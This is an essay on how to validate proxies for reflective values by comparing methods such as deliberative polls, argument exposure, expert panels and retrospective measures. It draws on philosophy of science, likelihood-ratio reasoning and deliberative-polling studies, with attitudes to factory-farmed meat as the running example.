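# Validating measures of reflective values by comparing methods

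## What are reflective values, and why can they not be observed?

Reflective values are what a person or a public would value after adequate information, argument and thought. They may differ from baseline opinion, which is what people say when a researcher asks them a question before they have received any facts or arguments or had a chance to discuss it. The idea comes from moral philosophy, but it matters to anyone who wants to be guided by what people value and suspects that ordinary surveys record half-informed opinions. Researchers cannot observe reflective values directly, so they use proxies, which need to be checked. One obvious check is whether several different methods give the same answer.

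Factory farming produces cheap meat by raising large numbers of animals close together, mostly indoors. Suppose a survey company phones Ruth, who eats chicken most days, and asks whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. She thinks for perhaps ten seconds and says no. Over the following year she reads about how broiler chickens live, and hears the argument that anyone who wouldn't treat a dog this way should explain why a pig is different. She also hears that cheap meat matters a good deal to families with little money. She may come to think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, or she may keep her original view but now have reasons for it. A neighbour who said "wrong" on the phone, the morning after watching an upsetting documentary, may drop that view once he has worked out whether he objects to killing animals, to keeping them badly, or only to having watched it. The definition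 of reflective values doesn't specify which way a view will change, so a method that could detect only changes towards "wrong" would be a poor one.

### What counts as reflecting well

An idealising condition is an improvement in someone's situation that ought to make their judgment more reflective, such as more information or more time. The best-known account of how such conditions fit together is the political philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when she is able to decide rightly (for instance, she is reasonably well informed), her circumstances allow it (she is not frightened or upset), and she wants to get it right (she does not stand to gain or lose by the answer). She then looks for general principles that fit and explain her judgments,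 and where a principle clashes with a judgment she revises one or the other until they agree. Ruth might hold that tormenting a cat for fun is wrong and that her chicken dinner is fine. The principle "do not cause serious suffering for a small pleasure" explains her judgment about the cat but seems to conflict with the one about the dinner. She can give up the dinner, narrow the principle, or deny that the chicken suffered seriously. If she eats chicken most days, her judgment about the dinner may not be a considered one, because she stands to lose something by the answer. In the "wide" version that Rawls endorsed, she does all this after considering every principle her judgments might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments.

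Full-information theories replace the process with an imagined adviser. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, history and circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse, so the fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton treats moral rightness separately, so this account cannot by itself settle whether Ruth's dinner is wrong, but the idea of consulting a better-placed version of the same person can still be applied to that question.

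The rest of Lonnie's story shows why a moral question is harder to learn about from experience than thirst. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he buys a 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever working out why. Railton thinks that people learn a good deal about their interests this way, though he acknowledges that the mechanism is unreliable and that a person can live a normal life without recognising some of his most fundamental interests. Ruth gets almost no such feedback, because any suffering fell on the chicken and did not change how her dinner tasted.

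Philosophers disagree, too, about which conditions belong on the list. Rawls would discard judgments that a person makes with hesitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that this is premature, because reflection might find good support for a judgment the person held only weakly. Ruth, for example, may feel uneasy about the chicken and be unable to say why. A researcher who drops "don't know" answers from a survey in effect sides with Rawls, whether or not she realizes it. Some philosophers would also exclude judgments based on factual errors before reflection begins, but defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly prefer to sort those out during reflection.

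### Whose values, and values about what

A study could try to measure Ruth's reflective values or those of the public she belongs to. Ruth's are what she would value after adequate information, argument and thought. The public's can be defined in several ways, so researchers have to choose a definition. They could mean the spread of answers if every member reflected alone, say 55 per cent "wrong" and 45 per cent "not wrong", or the position people would reach by reasoning with one another. A third option is the overlapping consensus that Rawls looked for in his later work, in which people with different moral outlooks arrive at the same political principles, each for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian might both condemn battery cages but agree on little else.

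Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, defends a more modest role for the public, in which philosophers use public opinion as a source of judgments about particular cases. The reason is that the public's judgments are less influenced by prior commitment to a principle than philosophers' own. But if the public supplies the judgments and the philosopher does the reflecting, it is unclear whose reflective values result.

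The individual and collective targets can also differ numerically, because individual changes can cancel out in the total. For example, 40 of 100 people might say "wrong" at the start. After a year of reflection, 15 of those 40 might have dropped the view and 15 of the other 60 might have adopted it. The total would still be 40 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would not see that 30 people had changed their minds.

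Values also differ from policy opinions, by which I mean nothing grander than views about what a government or other institution should do.

Policy opinions mix values with beliefs about consequences. Ruth could think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat but oppose a ban because she expects imports from worse farms to replace the banned meat. Her brother could see nothing wrong with eating it but favour a ban because he worries about antibiotic resistance. If a convincing study of imports then leads Ruth to support the ban, she has changed her policy opinion without changing her values. Answers to the question about wrongness can also depend on factual beliefs, such as beliefs about what chickens feel, though to a lesser degree. A researcher measuring values therefore has to find out whether a changed answer reflects a change in values or in beliefs.

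### Why nobody can observe the target

If there is a fact about Ruth's reflective verdict, it is a fact about what would happen under conditions that do not exist. A researcher can brief her and record what she says next, but that gives only her opinion after one particular briefing. Whether she would say the same after a fuller one is another question about something that has not happened. Social scientists often get around this kind of difficulty by briefing a random half of the sample and using the difference between the two halves to estimate the average effect of the briefing. That works because one group received the briefing, whereas no group has received the complete knowledge and unlimited imagination that Railton grants to A+.

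No one can present all the relevant arguments either. Rawls said of the wide equilibrium that "it is doubtful whether one can ever reach this state", and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. Someone objects to utilitarianism, a utilitarian answers with a modified version, that version draws new objections, and the exchange continues with no obvious end. Whoever designs a study must therefore choose which arguments to present and in what order. Ten arguments can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and Rawls allowed that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up (whether idealisation yields a single answer at all is a separate dispute).

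Reflection may also change the person who does it. Norlin (1995) discusses this worry in a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati. To grasp every option fully, the ideal adviser may need emotional capacities that the ordinary person lacks. But someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Rosati also argues that an adviser able to appreciate very different lives from the inside would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer one life to another. Suppose Ruth could understand the case about chickens only by working on a farm for months, and came home tender towards birds for the first time. We could observe her new answer, but we could not tell from it whether she had discovered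 what she already valued or acquired a new value.

Norlin does not think Rosati has shown that the ideal adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments count only against accounts that require all the information there is, and that she might accept one that required only everything the person is capable of knowing. The word "adequate" in the definition of reflective values is a similar concession. It makes the standard easier for a person to meet but less exact, because someone has to decide how much is adequate, and two honest researchers could well disagree about that for factory farming.

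### Four proxies

A proxy is an observable result that researchers use in place of the target. Four kinds are in play.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, hold a moderated discussion and question experts. Participants gain information and hear from people who disagree with them, but they have little time and think in front of a group.

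Argument exposure means giving individuals arguments and recording how their judgments change. They usually don't discuss the arguments or have time to live with a conclusion.

An expert panel collects the judgments of people who have studied a question for a long time. On eating meat, these might be ethicists and animal-welfare scientists. Panellists have had time to think and know the arguments, but they are not a sample of the public. They may also have the attachment to principles that led Baderin to prefer the public's judgments about cases.

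For a retrospective measure, researchers ask people to judge one of their own earlier choices, values or changes of mind, such as a decision five years ago to give up meat. The idealising conditions are experience and elapsed time, with information and argument included only if the person happened to encounter them since.

At least one condition, that participants have no stake in the answer, is hard to meet with any of the four. Rawls wanted to exclude such a stake, but in a country where nearly everyone eats meat, few participants, expert or lay, are free of it.

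### Checking a measure without a known answer

The most direct way to test a measure is to check its criterion validity, which is its agreement with a known truth or with another measure direct enough to treat as the truth. For example, survey researchers can use official turnout records to check whether people who say they voted did. No such record exists for Ruth's reflective verdict. Researchers could score less thorough methods against a very thorough one, perhaps a year of paid study and discussion, but that method would need checking too, and they would have nothing to check it against.

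So researchers compare fallible measures with one another instead. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that aim to measure the same thing. If a deliberative poll and an argument-exposure study, both with samples of the same public, each found that opinion moved towards "wrong" by a similar amount, their results would converge. Researchers need some reason beforehand to think that the methods aim to measure the same thing. A poll of the public and an interview with one lapsed vegetarian may not, in which case neither agreement nor disagreement between them means much.

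A method has discriminant validity when its results do not agree strongly with measures of things it isn't meant to capture. If the people whose answers moved furthest in the poll also scored highest on a test of eagerness to please, the poll may have measured that eagerness. Campbell and Fiske, the psychologists who set out convergent and discriminant validation together in 1959, pointed out that test scores vary with the measuring procedure as well as with the trait being studied. They concluded that testing discriminant validity requires more than one trait as well as more than one method. Applying four methods only to the question of meat would therefore not be enough, and the researchers would need to use the same methods to measure something else, such as deference to authority. Psychologists still build on this design. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a paper for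 its 65th anniversary, proposes extending the framework while preserving the strengths of the original guidelines.

A measure of reflective values most needs to be distinct from baseline opinion, but discriminant validity is awkward to apply here. A method that only repeated what people had said on the phone would add nothing. Yet some people, possibly including Ruth, would hold the same views after reflection, so a high correlation with baseline opinion does not by itself show that a method has failed. Nor does a low correlation show that it has worked, since answers can also change because people are tired or the moderator was persuasive.

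## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

Physicists in 1900 had a similar problem, because nobody could see a molecule and some scientists doubted that molecules existed. If they did exist, a standard amount of any gas had to contain a fixed number of them, now called Avogadro's number. By 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin could list thirteen ways to calculate it. One used the rate at which tiny grains of resin thin out with height in water. The concentration of oxygen in the atmosphere halves over five kilometres. The encyclopedia biography *Jean Baptiste Perrin* explains that if the concentration of grains halved over a billionth of that height, a grain was a billion times as heavy as an oxygen molecule. For another method, physicists counted the helium atoms that radium emitted each second and measured the volume of helium that built up in a year. Others used the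 viscosity of gases, the blueness of the sky or the light from a hot furnace. The thirteen results ranged from 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³.

The colour of the sky and a speck of radium lead to nearly the same estimate of Avogadro's number, which would be hard to explain if there were no molecules. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote that "such agreement would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms". This argument from coincidence is easy to apply to reflective values. If a deliberative poll, an argument-exposure study, an expert panel and a retrospective measure all came out at "wrong" on factory-farmed meat, their agreement would seem hard to explain unless reflection leads to that answer.

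The agreement among Perrin's thirteen values was looser than it sounds. Eleven are above the modern value of about 6.02 × 10²³, and the average of all thirteen is about 10 per cent too high. He was right that molecules exist, but it would have been wrong to take the average as the true count. Similarly, four proxies could correctly indicate that reflection moves people towards "wrong" but all overestimate how many.

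Scientists also tend to look hardest for mistakes where results disagree. According to the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein's method based on the flow of liquids gave a value for Avogadro's number that disagreed with the one from Planck's radiation law, and he took the discrepancy seriously. In 1910 an experimenter in Perrin's laboratory tested the formula behind Einstein's method. The recalculated value, also given in the Collected Papers, was 6.56 × 10²³, close to the others. The correction was worth making, but if researchers recheck only the results that disagree, some of the final agreement comes from the rechecking. A team that audited its expert panel only when the panel contradicted the poll would produce agreement in the same way.

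### Agreement about something that was not there

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists using several techniques agreed on a structure that most scientists now consider an artefact. Stegenga and Menon describe how the biologist Fitz-James reported small bodies inside bacteria in 1960, named them mesosomes and suggested that they were organelles. He had preserved his bacteria in more than one way and looked at them through both light and electron microscopes, and he claimed to have seen mesosomes in living bacteria with a special stain. He explicitly cited the agreement between these methods as evidence. Other researchers purified mesosomes, and research into their function continued into the 1970s. New ways of preserving bacteria then helped persuade most scientists that mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon argue that Fitz-James's techniques all relied on the same step in preparing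 the samples, so a fault in that step could show up under any microscope.

A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on the same step. In 1944 the bacteriologist Oswald Avery and his colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn a harmless strain of bacteria into a virulent one. These included a chemical analysis of the substance and a test showing that an enzyme that breaks down DNA made it inactive. Critics pointed out that all six results came from samples purified in the same way. The tests then available could miss up to 5 per cent protein in a sample, and that protein might have caused the change in the bacteria. Avery's group was right about DNA, but the objection was reasonable, because six results that depend on one doubtful purification are weaker evidence than six results usually are.

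### Why the ratios multiply

How much less can be worked out with likelihood ratios. Let H be the hypothesis that reflection favours some view X, and let E1 and E2 be the findings of two methods that both favour X. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds of H by this ratio. For the two findings together the ratio is

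P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not-H).

Now suppose that the findings are conditionally independent, so that once we fix whether H is true, knowing one finding tells us nothing more about the other. Then we can split the top into P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H) and the bottom into P(E1 | not-H) × P(E2 | not-H). Regrouping gives

(P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not-H)) × (P(E2 | H) / P(E2 | not-H)),

which is the ratio for the first finding times the ratio for the second. If both are above one, the product is larger than either, so two agreeing findings always support H more than one does. We had to use independence twice, once assuming that H is true and once assuming that it is false. We did not have to assume that the results are uncorrelated overall. Two good thermometers agree all year because both follow the temperature, and nobody holds that against them.

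Suppose each of our methods favours X with probability 0.7 if reflection favours X, and with probability 0.4 if it does not. A favourable result from one method then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and raises a prior probability of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) to 1.75/2.75, about 0.64. Four conditionally independent favourable results have a combined ratio of 1.75⁴, about 9.4, and raise the same prior to about 0.90. A result against X would halve the odds, since 0.3/0.6 is 0.5. If all four methods share a bias so strong that they always give the same answer, the last three add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.64.

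Most real cases will fall somewhere in between, and even a small risk of shared bias costs a lot. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a common influence makes the four methods behave as one, and otherwise they are independent. The ratio is then

(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁴) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4⁴) ≈ 4.5,

less than half of what it was, and the probability of H is about 0.82. Adding more methods eventually makes this worse. If ten methods all favoured X, the ratio would be only about 2.4. Ten independent methods would all favour X less than 3 per cent of the time even if H were true, so their unanimity is mostly a sign that something other than H is making them agree.

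I made up the 0.7 and the 0.4, and nobody can estimate the real figures without known answers to score the methods against. If a method favours X as often when H is false as when it is true, its likelihood ratio is one, and agreement among four such methods would not be evidence about H.

### Different procedures are not enough

Stegenga and Menon call evidence "ontically independent" when it comes from different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that this isn't enough for agreement to strengthen a conclusion, though they think many philosophers have assumed it is. In their counterexample, a detective investigating a murder finds a blond hair and some type A blood that must be the murderer's. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. Of these, 60 per cent are blond, compared with 40 per cent of the other suspects, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Each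 clue alone favours La Jolla by a ratio of 1.5, so multiplying the ratios as if the clues were independent gives 2.25. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects are blond and have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The real ratio for the pair is therefore 0.5, and the two clues together lower the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 0.5 to about 0.33.

The dependence is among the suspects. Both laboratory tests are sound, and they share no important assumptions. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not claim that such reversals are common in science. With reflective values, a milder problem seems much more likely, in which two agreeing results provide some evidence, but less than multiplying their individual strengths would suggest. A deliberative poll and an argument-exposure study can use different staff, rooms and statistics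 and still recruit the same sort of person.

Stegenga and Menon doubt that anyone ever has methods with nothing in common, so they allow methods to share an assumption if it is secure enough, and they give wave optics as an example. All four proxies assume that people can put their values into words when asked, which is less secure than wave optics.

### Separate sources and separate tests

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two ways evidence can vary. Their model has a hypothesis, some testable consequences of it, and two sources that report whether a consequence holds. A reliable source reports correctly, while an unreliable one is biased and gives the same answer whatever the truth is. The two sources can share their reliability, so that both are reliable or both have the same bias, or each can be reliable or biased independently of the other. They can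 also report on the same consequence or on different ones.

The consequences here are what people would say under particular idealising conditions. If people would answer "wrong" on reflection, we would expect them to lean that way after a balanced briefing and a discussion, and we would expect those who gave up meat years ago to stand by the decision. A deliberative poll tests the first expectation and a retrospective measure tests the second, so the two methods test separate consequences. Whether their reliability is also separate depends on things like who wrote the questions and who paid for the work. Replacing the poll with an argument-exposure study would leave most of the possible bias in place if the researcher kept the same briefing pack and questionnaire.

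The earlier figures of 0.7 and 0.4 fit this model if each source is reliable with probability 0.6, an unreliable source leans towards X with probability 0.55, and a consequence holds with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Two favourable reports then give these results, again starting from 0.5.

| Reliability of the two sources | Consequence tested | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
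|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Same | 1.75 | 0.64 |
| Shared | Different | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| Separate | Same | 2.32 | 0.70 |
| Separate | Different | 3.06 | 0.75 |

Claveau and Grenier prove that two reports always support a hypothesis more if they test different consequences of it and have separate reliability than if they test the same consequence and share reliability. They also prove that separate reliability always gives more support than shared reliability, whether or not the consequences differ, but that testing different consequences does not always give more support than testing the same one twice.

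Repeating a poll can sometimes support a hypothesis more than testing a different consequence of it. Let H be the hypothesis that a year of reflection would persuade people who like chicken to say "wrong". Suppose that a weekend of discussion would persuade them with probability 0.25 if H is true and 0.01 if it is false. Suppose also that each study has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives a favourable result with probability 0.25. One favourable poll raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.66. If an unconnected team repeats the poll and gets the same result, the probability rises to 0.85. If the second team instead gets a favourable result for a different consequence that is just as rarely true, it rises only to 0.79. The repeat poll makes us more confident that the shift was real, and a real shift is close to proof of H. The other study reports something that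 was unlikely even if H is true, so we have more reason to suspect that it is biased.

When two reports have shared reliability, the second can lower the probability of the hypothesis even if it is favourable. In another of Claveau and Grenier's cases, one report raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.79, and a second favourable report about a different consequence lowers it to 0.67, because a common bias now looks like the better explanation of both.

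These reversals occur only when the consequence being tested is better at ruling the hypothesis in than at ruling it out, which Claveau and Grenier note is quite usual in medical screening tests. The reversals cover 28 per cent of the model's possible settings when reliability is shared and 18 per cent when it is separate, but these figures don't measure how often real studies fall into those settings. When Claveau and Grenier allow for degrees of separation, they also find cases in which a partial step towards separate reliability lowers the support, though full separation never does. They conclude that seeking varied evidence is a rule of thumb with exceptions. For someone with money for one more study of meat-eating, the safer part of the rule to follow is changing the people who run it.

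The value of agreement as evidence depends largely on how we assume unreliable methods fail. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, found that several independent instruments can confirm a hypothesis less than one instrument does. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe a version of that model in which an unreliable instrument gives random answers, so getting the same answer twice is a reason to think the instrument works. In Claveau and Grenier's model, an unreliable source always leans the same way, so a repeated answer is no reason to trust it. A second deliberative poll by the same organisers is therefore worth having if such polls mostly fail because small groups are unpredictable, but worth very little if they mostly fail because the organisers' views bias the results.

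### Ruling out other explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. One of his reasons concerns the half of the derivation that assumes H is false. H can usually be false in many ways, and some of them would produce the same findings. If organisers who want people to eat less meat have picked the arguments for a poll, a result favouring "wrong" makes it more likely that their next study will favour "wrong" too, whatever people would conclude on reflection.

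His other reason comes from how scientists work. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He wondered whether the cause was the unusual shape of that particular pollen, so he tried other plants. To check whether it was some force peculiar to living things, he tried powdered minerals. The particles still moved. His experiments were nearly identical and could have failed for many of the same reasons, yet Perrin later relied on this kind of variety when he argued that the movement came from inside the liquid. On Schupbach's account, each new experiment was useful because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

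He turns this into three conditions. A rival explanation must compete with H and account for the agreement so far. We must have a new method that we would expect to give the same result if H is the explanation and a different result if the rival is. And when we run that method, it must give the same result. How much H gains depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier findings. Suppose that after two studies we give H a probability of 0.5, an explanation in terms of education 0.3, and everything else 0.2. A third study in which people with little schooling also come to say "wrong" might rule out the education explanation without changing the relative probabilities of the others, and H would rise to 0.5/0.7, about 0.71. If we had given education only 0.02, the same study would raise H from 0.50 to 0.51.

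A rival explanation can compete with H even if both could be true. People might say "wrong" to look kind and also be people who would say "wrong" after reflection. But once we accept that they answered to look kind, their answers give us no further reason to believe anything about what they would say after reflection. Schupbach allows for this case, in which ruling out the rival restores the support the earlier findings would otherwise have given H.

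Agreement between methods of measuring reflective values has at least four possible explanations other than reflection. One is education and class. Nearly all ethicists have been to university, and people who agree to spend a weekend discussing farm policy may well have more schooling and free time than those who decline. If reflection explains the agreement, people who left school early and work long hours should change their views in the same direction when someone pays them to take part. Their views should stay the same if the agreement arises only because people with more schooling are more willing to follow an argument in the form that ethicists like.

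Social desirability, the wish to give answers that make a good impression, could affect a moderated discussion and an interview about one's past equally. Calling cruelty wrong requires no sacrifice and makes a person sound decent. A secret ballot would help, especially if participants knew that the moderator would never see their votes. If a shift in views disappeared in the ballot, that would be evidence against reflection as its cause.

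The organisers' framing includes the choice of arguments, their order and the wording of the question. One institute might write the briefing for a poll, reuse it in an online study and invite the expert panel. Having a second institute with the same politics repeat the work would change the staff but probably not the framing. Having a poultry farmers' association write the materials would be more useful. If participants still answered "wrong", it would be difficult to attribute that to the briefing, whereas a different answer would show that the earlier agreement depended partly on who wrote it.

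The fourth rival explanation is the culture of the moment, and I do not know of a good way to exclude it. Everyone who takes part in the four proxies, including the experts, is alive now. A retrospective measure may reach back twenty years, but the person still judges with today's opinions. Running the studies in countries with very different attitudes to animals would rule out an explanation specific to one country, but not one that they all share.

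In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) thinks Schupbach's account fits Brown's particles well, because movements in the liquid would directly explain what he saw. She argues that it fails for a large class of cases in which scientists compare theoretical models, because a fact about the world explains a model's output only if the model is adequate for the purpose. In her example, a person's weight explains the reading on bathroom scales only if the scales work. Similarly, reflective values explain the result of a deliberative poll only if the poll tracks them. The hypothesis that must be compared with its rivals is therefore that reflection favours "wrong" and that these methods can detect it, which starts out less probable than the claim about reflection alone.

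### A test where the answers are known

Nobody can say how far to trust a group of methods that agree about reflective values, but *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studies a case where the right answers are available. Some researchers use language models to imitate survey respondents. Zerhoudi had six models from four families answer 60 questions as if they were randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys by the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey. He tested whether disagreement among the models would show which estimates were wrong, meaning more than ten percentage points off after allowing for sampling error.

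Disagreement was a much better sign of error when the models compared two countries than when they described one. When they estimated the difference between two countries, a wrong estimate showed more disagreement than a right one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they estimated the share of people in one country who would give a certain answer, the figure was 71 per cent. In a secondary analysis of questions with ordered answers, disagreement was close to useless for a country's average answer (51 per cent) and for the full spread of answers (47 per cent).

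The reason seems to be shared bias. Zerhoudi found that 58 per cent of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, which their disagreement could not reveal. About two thirds of that common part was also the same in every country. If all six models overstate support for something by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, they agree and are wrong about both countries, but their estimate of the difference between the countries is still correct. He tested this by measuring the bias on each question in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 points to 12.9, while the disagreement among the models did not change. When he shuffled the corrections among unrelated questions, the error rose.

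Agreement between the models still helped somewhat with the differences between countries. The survey samples were too small to confirm or refute roughly half of the estimated differences. Of the rest, 63.7 per cent were wrong. Excluding the fifth with the most disagreement lowered this to 54.8 per cent.

Language models may share more of their errors than a poll, a panel and a set of interviews would, since developers train them on much of the same text. The models in Zerhoudi's study were also imitating baseline opinion, so the percentages do not carry over to reflective values. The distinction between shares and differences probably does. How many people would call factory-farmed meat wrong after reflection is a share, the kind of measure for which agreement was least informative. Whether they would object more to battery cages than to free-range farming is a question about a difference.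 If the wish to look kind adds ten points to both answers, the difference between them stays the same. A stronger wish to look kind when asked about cages would distort the difference, and the errors in Zerhoudi's study did include a shared part that varied by country, about a fifth of the total variance. He could measure that part because pollsters had already asked real people the same questions.

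## What does a deliberative poll measure?

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Researchers drew a random sample of registered voters from most of Britain and interviewed 869 of them at home. At the end of each interview, they invited the person to a weekend in Manchester, offering expenses, £50 and the prospect of being on television. The 301 people who came had a booklet to read beforehand that set out the main proposals and the arguments for and against them. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups of ten to twenty, each with a trained moderator. Participants spent about five and a half hours in these groups and another five questioning experts and politicians, then filled in the same policy questionnaire again.

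James Fishkin, the political scientist who proposed the method, claims that it shows what the public would think if people had a better chance to think. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, call the result a glimpse of a hypothetical public, more engaged and better informed than the real one. For these claims to be true, the weekend must have changed the participants' minds, people who stayed at home would probably have had to change theirs in the same way if they had attended, and the changes must have been improvements. A control group can show whether the weekend had an effect, and random sampling makes it more plausible that other people would have responded similarly. Neither shows that anyone moved closer to what they would think after adequate reflection.

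In the Manchester poll, the average answer changed on 35 of 52 questions by more than chance would easily explain. Support for sending more offenders to prison, for instance, fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. The average answer on the death penalty barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.79, but 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time. Some of them would have done so without any discussion, because people often answer the same survey question differently on different occasions. The poll had no control group, so its results can't show how many.

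The poll also can't show whether the participants' values changed, because the researchers asked about values only in the first interview. They did not expect the answers to change much. Participants learned a great deal. For example, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points. Someone who lost faith in prison after learning this may have wanted less crime all along.

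This is close to what the method's designers intend. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define the opinion a person would hold with unlimited information and thought as the one that best fits his or her values and interests. On that definition, a person's values stay fixed, and reflection brings opinions about policy into line with them. A deliberative poll with the usual questions therefore measures reflective opinion about policy. To learn about reflective values, the organisers would have to ask Ruth before and after the event whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, as well as whether she would ban battery cages.

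### What a control group adds

In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union met outside Brussels for Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll on immigration and climate change. The organisers had telephoned 3,000 people in April and invited a random 600 of them. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compares the 348 participants with 729 people from a separate random sample who did not attend. Both groups answered the same questions in April and August.

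| Average score, from 0 to 10 | Participants, April | Participants, August | Control group, April | Control group, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of immigrants | 5.47 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Putting the climate before economic growth | 5.87 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Thinking of oneself as European | 7.11 | 7.53 | 6.76 | 6.83 |
| Overall view of the EU | 4.68 | 4.99 | 4.47 | 4.53 |

Participants became more tolerant of immigrants, greener, and better disposed towards the EU, though the EU was not a discussion topic. Each change was less than half a point. The climate scores show why a control group matters. Participants' scores rose by 0.45, but those of the control group, who did not attend, rose by 0.24, so the simple difference is only 0.21. After adjusting for starting positions and factors such as education and party, Sanders estimated that attending raised climate scores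 by 0.37 and tolerance of immigrants by 0.38.

Part of the change wore off. The participants' climate score fell from 6.65 at the end of the event to 6.32 in August, although their tolerance of immigrants kept rising slightly. More surprisingly, the climate score had already reached 6.29 when they arrived, before the first discussion. By then they had received the briefing and had probably told their friends about the trip, but an election campaign was also under way. Nobody interviewed the control group at that point, so we can't separate these influences.

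America in One Room was a larger event with a longer follow-up. In 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing five national issues, including immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, compared with a control group, participants became markedly less divided by party on policy and less hostile towards the other side. According to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), participants still differed from the control group about a year later in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement. This is good evidence that a weekend of deliberation can have effects a year later, but weaker evidence that participants left with settled opinions, since voters who become more engaged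 may well keep changing their minds.

### Why opinions moved

If opinions at Europolis changed through reflection, the data should show some trace of it. Sanders looked for one by testing five explanations for the changes. One was that the participants were people who change their minds easily. They were more interested in politics than the control group, better informed, better educated and more often women. He reweighted them to match the control group on interest, education and gender, and the effects remained. But reweighting cannot correct for open-mindedness, which nobody measured, and Sanders calls this explanation "not proven" rather than false.

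The other four concerned what happened to people during the event. Participants whose scores on a knowledge quiz rose most did not consistently change their opinions more than others. How highly a discussion group rated its own discussions also made little difference. If people had conformed to their group, those who started above its average should have moved down and those below it should have moved up, but this happened on only one question, and only among those above the average. Finally, Sanders tested whether people changed more if they had found the briefing, the experts, the politicians or the informal conversations useful, and found almost no effect. By his count, four of the 72 effects he estimated were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

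Liberal-minded academics generally run these events, and Sanders suspected that their outlook might influence participants however hard they tried to be neutral. The European Community had paid for Europolis, and participants left with a more favourable view of the EU. Sanders proposed testing this idea by running events that are identical except for the outlook they convey. Without such an experiment, the idea rests mainly on the failure of other explanations, and his measures of those were crude, since a short quiz can easily miss the one fact that changed somebody's mind.

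An earlier experiment in Connecticut gives some reason to think that discussion matters more than atmosphere. In March 2002, 132 people from New Haven and nearby towns met to discuss the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, randomly assigned half of the sixteen discussion groups to begin with the airport and half to begin with taxes, and the groups swapped topics after lunch. Everyone filled in a questionnaire between the two discussions, when they had all read the same briefing and met the same kind of people but had discussed only one of the topics.

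Discussing taxes clearly moved people towards sharing revenue. Farrar and colleagues scored people from −1 to 1 on how far they preferred sharing without compulsion to letting each town keep its own revenue. Between the first interview and the midday questionnaire, people who had discussed taxes moved 0.313 towards sharing, while those who had discussed the airport moved 0.012 away from it. The airport groups then discussed taxes and moved 0.318 towards sharing. Support for expanding airport flights over ending them fell by 0.168 among people who had discussed the airport and by 0.085 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

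Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year, compared with seven on revenue sharing. They point out that a small shift on a familiar issue could mean either that people already hold roughly the opinion they would reach with full information, or that they hold a mistaken one too firmly for a weekend of deliberation to change. It would be hard to tell which in a poll on eating meat, because most people have had decades to form a habit.

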